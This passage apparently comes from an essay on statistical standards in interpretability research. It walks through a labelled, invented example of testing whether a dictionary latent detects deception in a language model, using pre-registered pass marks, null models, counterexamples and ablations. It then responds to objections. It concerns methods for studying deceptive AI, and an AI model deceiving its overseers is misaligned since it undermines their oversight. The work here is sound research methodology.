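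Suppose that a team wants to find a latent for deception. Every number in this example is invented. The dictionary has 16,384 latents, and the team has 2,000 texts written by the model, half of them deceptive. Before starting, the team publishes its claim: one latent is active when the model writes something deceptive, and the model deceives less when the latent is ablated. It also publishes these pass marks:

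| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search all latents, using half the texts | Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 0.1 | 240 pass, and the team takes the strongest |
| Separate deceptive from honest texts in the other half | AUROC of at least 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Repeat the search with shuffled labels 99 times | p ≤ 0.05 | Best null result 0.54, so p = 1/100 = 0.01 |
| Repeat the search in dictionaries for 20 randomised networks | p ≤ 0.05 | Best null result 0.81, so p = 1/21 ≈ 0.048 |
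| Train four more dictionaries from new seeds | The latent reappears in at least three | Three |
| Honest texts about lying, such as court reports | Active on at most 10% | 72% |
| Deceptive texts that don't mention lying | Active on at least 60% | 14% |
| Ablate it and 50 latents with similar activity | p ≤ 0.05 | 11 of the 50 have at least as large an effect, so p = 12/51 ≈ 0.24 |

The latent passes every comparison with a null model but still fails as a latent for deception. It does well on the original texts because the deceptive ones often mention lies and secrets. It beats the randomised networks because training has grouped many words about dishonesty together, whereas latents in a random network mostly respond to single words. Two annotators who don't know the team's aim label it "accusations of lying" and "talk about dishonesty".

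The team should reject the published claim. "Talk about dishonesty" is a plausible replacement, but the team thought of it after seeing these results, so they need to test it on new texts. As with the reasoning latents, one latent failing doesn't show that the model has no representation of deception.

The team could have accepted the claim for this model and this kind of text if the latent had been active on 6 percent of the honest texts about lying and 71 percent of the deceptive texts that don't mention lying, and if ablating it had reduced deception more than any of the 50 comparison ablations did (p = 1/51 ≈ 0.02). Even then, the team should have reported that 239 other latents passed the first search.

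### Objections to stricter standards

Researchers would discover very little if they had to register every look at a feature dictionary. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that only generates hypotheses. The exemption is reasonable as long as the results are still treated as hypotheses, but the history of automatic labels shows that people can easily drop the caveats from a tentative name when they reuse it.

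Better methods have helped, and others expect them to solve the problem without more statistics. But Minder and colleagues needed a separate test to show that BatchTopK had helped with crosscoders. According to the position paper, many proposed improvements, such as limits on a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time.

A third view is that usefulness is the test, so a label doesn't have to be true if the tool works. This is a good standard for many engineering purposes, and Sheshadri and colleagues apply it directly. But measuring usefulness requires a control. If we didn't know that the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time through conversation alone, a 40 percent success rate with a new tool would look like evidence that the tool helps. A tool's usefulness also doesn't justify every claim about how it works, as the steering experiments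 with reasoning latents showed.

A more practical difficulty is that some controls are expensive. The position paper points out that shuffling labels or rotating activations requires at most one run of the model per input, and that researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. But each randomised network needs its own dictionary, so 20 random copies mean training 20 more dictionaries, which few groups could afford for a large model. A group with little money could start with held-out texts, shuffled labels and a few dozen counterexamples. In the invented example, the counterexamples were among the cheapest tests and were enough to refute the label.
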